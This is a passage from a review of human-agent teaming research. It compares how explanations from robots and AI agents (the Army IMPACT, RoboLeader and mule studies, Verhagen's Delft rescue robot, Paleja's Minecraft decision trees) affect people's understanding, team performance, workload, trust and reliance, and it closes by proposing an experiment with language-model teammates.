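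This result seems to conflict with the corridor example, in which the most useful thing the robot could report was that its map was older than the aftershock. Both messages give the age of the agent's information, but an operator can't tell from "1 hour" whether the information is still correct, since fog may clear in an hour or last all day. The Army review describes the time as ambiguous and hard to interpret. "Older than the aftershock" should be easier to use because it identifies the event that could have made the map wrong, although the experiment did not test a message of that kind. The result is at least a reason not to assume that a bare timestamp will help.

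In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on how often they accepted wrong recommendations. When shown reasons, participants who had described themselves as unlikely to become complacent about automation did better than the others. According to the Army review, the reasons seemed to hurt the complacency-prone participants more than they helped anyone else. Perhaps people who can compare the routes themselves need the agent's reasons less, and some will use a reason as an excuse not to compare.

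### Agents that act but don't err

IMPACT and RoboLeader made mistakes but waited for approval before acting. In the other main experiments described below, the agent acted by itself, but the researchers did not test how people responded to wrong actions. The Delft study of communicated trust had the same gap. The case that matters most to the rescuer, an agent that acts on its own and is sometimes wrong, therefore has the least evidence.

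Rieger and colleagues found that people who knew about an AI's specific weakness were better at supervising a changing process, particularly when the AI was wrong. In his thesis at Delft, Verhagen measured appropriate reliance in teams whose members depended on each other in different ways. He found the first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with the agent. That experiment examined how the team worked, not what the agent explained, but the result makes sense because someone carrying one end of a beam notices immediately when the robot at the other end has trouble with the load.

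### What people understood

Explanations have a clearer effect on understanding than on anything else. In the mule experiment, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Each participant used four displays. One showed basic information, and the other three successively added reasons, projected outcomes and uncertainty.

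People predicted the mule's future best when the display included projected outcomes. They also understood its reasoning better than when the display showed only basic information and reasons. It may be easier to understand why a robot is hurrying after seeing that it is projected to arrive late. Adding information about uncertainty produced no further gain. Surprisingly, Bhaskara also reports that adding reasons to the basic information did not significantly improve people's understanding of the mule's reasoning.

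Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, gave people a readable version of the agent's whole policy. A person and a software robot had to build a house together in the game Minecraft. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and another used that inference to decide what the robot should do. The screen could show the trees with the current path highlighted, only their results as short phrases, or neither.

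In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched episodes of about ten minutes and answered questions every two minutes. Neither the status phrases nor the tree improved their knowledge of what was happening, probably because they could already see both players' screens. Both improved their understanding of the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their ability to predict what the robot would do next or in other circumstances. This makes sense because the tree shows the robot's policy, which covers situations that haven't happened yet, while a status phrase describes only the present.

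Verhagen's first Delft experiment shows that the benefit also depends on how closely people work with the agent. In a simulated search and rescue mission, 72 people worked with a virtual robot that communicated in one of four ways. The first, a silent robot, sent messages only to ask for help. The second reported what it was doing and what it had found, and the third also gave its reasons. The fourth, an adaptive robot, generally gave each kind of reason only once and sent only the most important messages when time was short.

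Each participant completed two missions. In one, the person and the robot had separate victims to rescue and could work mostly independently. In the other, they shared one list of victims, and the robot needed help to carry critically injured adults and to tell injured boys from girls. The researchers paused each mission twice to ask participants about the robot.

| The robot's communication | Correct answers when working separately | Correct answers when depending on each other |
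|---|---|---|
| Silent except to ask for help | 18% | 56% |
| Disclosed actions and findings | 42% | 59% |
| Disclosed and explained | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |

When people and robots worked separately, people learned much more from any robot that talked than from the silent one, but giving reasons did not significantly improve on disclosure alone. When people and robots depended on each other, even people with the silent robot answered more than half the questions correctly, and only people with the robot that always explained itself did significantly better.

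The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed. In the second mission, two of the eight questions were about which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify. The explaining robot had stated those limits in its reasons, for instance that it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. The advantage is still useful, because a teammate who knows what the robot can't carry can plan for it.

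### Whether the team did better

Understanding an agent better doesn't guarantee that a person and the agent will perform better as a team. In their second experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people build the house with the robot, which could gather materials and craft some items but couldn't build. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers classed 17 people as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast they had built the house alone, then measured how long each team took.

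Novices finished significantly faster with the short status phrases than with either no explanation or the decision tree, although the tree had given viewers in the first experiment the fullest understanding. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the screen showed both of the robot's trees instead of only the one that chose its actions.

The tree on the screen was the robot's actual policy, so its explanation accuracy was as high as possible. It was also small, with only four possible outcomes, but experts still lost time. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about its policy took attention and told them little they could use. Unlike the viewers in the first experiment, who only had to watch and read, the builders also had to finish a house.

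These groups are small, and the researchers separated experts from novices only after seeing two clusters in the building times, so a larger study might not find the same division. The robot was also designed to be helpful, so participants had little need to check it for mistakes. If it had sometimes gathered the wrong materials, an expert who read the tree might have saved more time than they spent reading it.

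In an earlier Army experiment with a similar result, Wright and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose routes for a team of soldiers accompanied by a robot. Participants used less fuel when the display explained the options than when it only showed them, but adding predictions of total resource use led them to use more fuel than with the explanation alone. Battery use did not differ significantly between the versions. In an experiment without the robot, the displays did not affect the resources people used.

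Bhaskara concludes from the early Army studies that giving an agent's reasons tends to improve performance, but that adding more information doesn't reliably improve it further. The Army researchers are more optimistic and see benefits in all three levels of their model. The disagreement is partly about which experiment deserves more weight. IMPACT supports the fuller display, while RoboLeader suggests that one extra detail can make a good explanation less useful. Each result probably holds for its own task. The students in IMPACT assessed one plan at a time, while the participants in RoboLeader also had to look for threats and answer command.

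### Workload and time

Extra information made no significant difference to overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire in any of the Army's IMPACT, RoboLeader and mule studies. The questionnaire measures how hard people feel they are working, so these results give little support to designers' frequent worry that explanations will overload people. In Verhagen's experiment, workload did not differ significantly with the robot's style of communication, though it rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100 when the person and the robot depended on each other.

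Explanations can take time even when they don't make people feel more burdened. Students in the second IMPACT experiment took significantly longer to decide when the display showed more information, although those in the first did not. In the soldiers' experiment, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had the agent's reasons to read. In a study by Helldin and colleagues (2014), cited in the Army review, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target identification but slowed decisions and increased workload.

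A questionnaire at the end of a mission could easily miss a delay of a few seconds. If the robot is about to step onto a weak floor, those seconds matter more to the rescuer than how tired they feel afterwards. Bhaskara points out that researchers had not tested whether time pressure weakens the benefits of disclosure. They also had not tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that people in a hurry may need only the agent's proposed action and its likely outcome.

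### Trust moves in different directions

The results on trust are the least consistent. In the mule experiment, people trusted the robot most when it showed its projected outcomes, and slightly but not significantly less when it also showed uncertainty. In the first IMPACT experiment, trust in the agent's recommendations rose significantly only when the agent showed both its reasons and its uncertainty.

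People who saw RoboLeader's short reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but they also trusted the system least and found it least usable. The differences in trust were small, but lower trust makes sense if the reasons let people see when RoboLeader was wrong. A designer who chose whichever of the three versions operators trusted most would have picked one that made them more complacent.

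People trusted Verhagen's robot much more when it talked. A trust rating from someone who had worked with the silent robot had only about a 23% chance of being higher than a rating picked at random from the whole experiment, counting ties as half. For the three talking robots, the chance was between 58% and 61%, so giving reasons made little difference to trust once the robot disclosed what it was doing.

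People also relied more on some of the talking robots. Verhagen measured reliance as the share of victims whom the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. It was significantly higher with the explaining and adaptive robots than with the silent one, and higher with the adaptive robot than with the one that only disclosed. Relying more on the robot was safe because it didn't misjudge or drop victims, but the same increase could have been harmful with a robot that made mistakes. Reliance fell sharply when the person and the robot depended on each other, at least partly because the robot then couldn't carry some of the victims.

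Paleja and colleagues' builders, experts and novices alike, also rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed its decision tree than when it explained nothing. Yet the tree did not help novices as the short phrases did, and explanations slowed the experts down, so liking an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps.

*Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse in an experiment where 44 people set up a simulated computer network with an "AI" teammate, played by a researcher following a script. The person connected the cables while the AI configured the devices. In one exercise the AI only announced when it was starting and finishing a task. In the other it also displayed its commands and explained why it was using them. It asked half the participants for permission before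 each action and went ahead without asking the rest.

Participants rated the agent that explained less as significantly more trustworthy (1.96 against 1.77 on a five-point scale) and more competent (1.84 against 1.67). Whether the agent asked permission made no significant difference. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the extra messages may have overloaded people while they were working. This is plausible because most participants had some experience of this kind of work, and only 14% asked the agent for further explanation.

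The trust scores are puzzling, however. The paper describes 1 as strong disagreement with statements such as "the agent was trustworthy" and 5 as strong agreement, which would mean that participants strongly distrusted both versions of an agent that was apparently doing its job. The scale may have run the other way in the data, with low numbers meaning agreement. If so, the result would reverse, and participants trusted the agent that explained more. The published figures aren't enough to tell which reading is right, so the experiment is weak evidence that explanations reduce trust.

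Explanations may also affect how people see their own part in a decision. In his work on firefighting, Verhagen found that people took on greater moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences of a choice. This may be more valuable than greater trust in the agent when a robot leaves someone to decide which of two casualties to reach first.

### When people want an explanation

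If an explanation takes time to read, its timing matters as much as its content. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes experts who could ask an agent for explanations while they worked with it. The experts found explanations useful but seldom asked for one, mainly because they were short of time. They asked most often when the agent disagreed with their own first decision. When the agent decided very quickly, they felt overwhelmed and thought they learned more by watching it than by reading its explanations.

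That fits the contrastive view of explanation, but it also means that when an expert and an agent make the same mistake, nothing prompts the expert to ask for an explanation.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, finds that teams often prefer an AI that doesn't explain itself continuously while they work. Explanations work better when something specific triggers them, such as low confidence, a complex situation or a risky action. Hauptman and colleagues asked 12 of their participants to help design an AI teammate for a network support team. Consistent with the review, they found that what the agent should explain, and when, depended on what the team needed to know at the time.

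Research on spaceflight gives some support to using low confidence as a trigger for explanation. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI adviser. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and fuller explanations improved their performance particularly in those cases. The AI only gave advice, so people may have had more time to read than they would beside a moving robot.

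The kind of explanation may matter as well as the amount. Most of the Army displays changed the amount by adding layers, so when a new layer failed, it is hard to tell whether it was useless or the screen was already too crowded. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation more directly, in a changing simulator. It assesses performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together, which is valuable because Paleja and colleagues' results show how much people's preferences can differ from what helps them.

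### Language-model teammates

None of the team experiments described here used a language model as the agent. Paleja and colleagues wrote their robot's decision trees by hand, Verhagen's robot followed fixed rules, and the chatting teammate in Hauptman and colleagues' experiment was a person. The closest evidence on language models comes from Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, but its participants only judged recorded moves.

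Applying the results to language models is risky because the reasons on the IMPACT students' screens were true, but a language model's stated reason may not be the real one.

An experiment on this question would let a language-model agent act while a person does other work, have the agent make mistakes at known points, and record whether and when the person steps in. It would vary whether the agent gave reasons and whether those reasons were true. The person would need enough independent information to notice at least some of the mistakes, as the IMPACT students had in their intelligence messages. Otherwise, a failure to step in would provide little evidence about the explanation.
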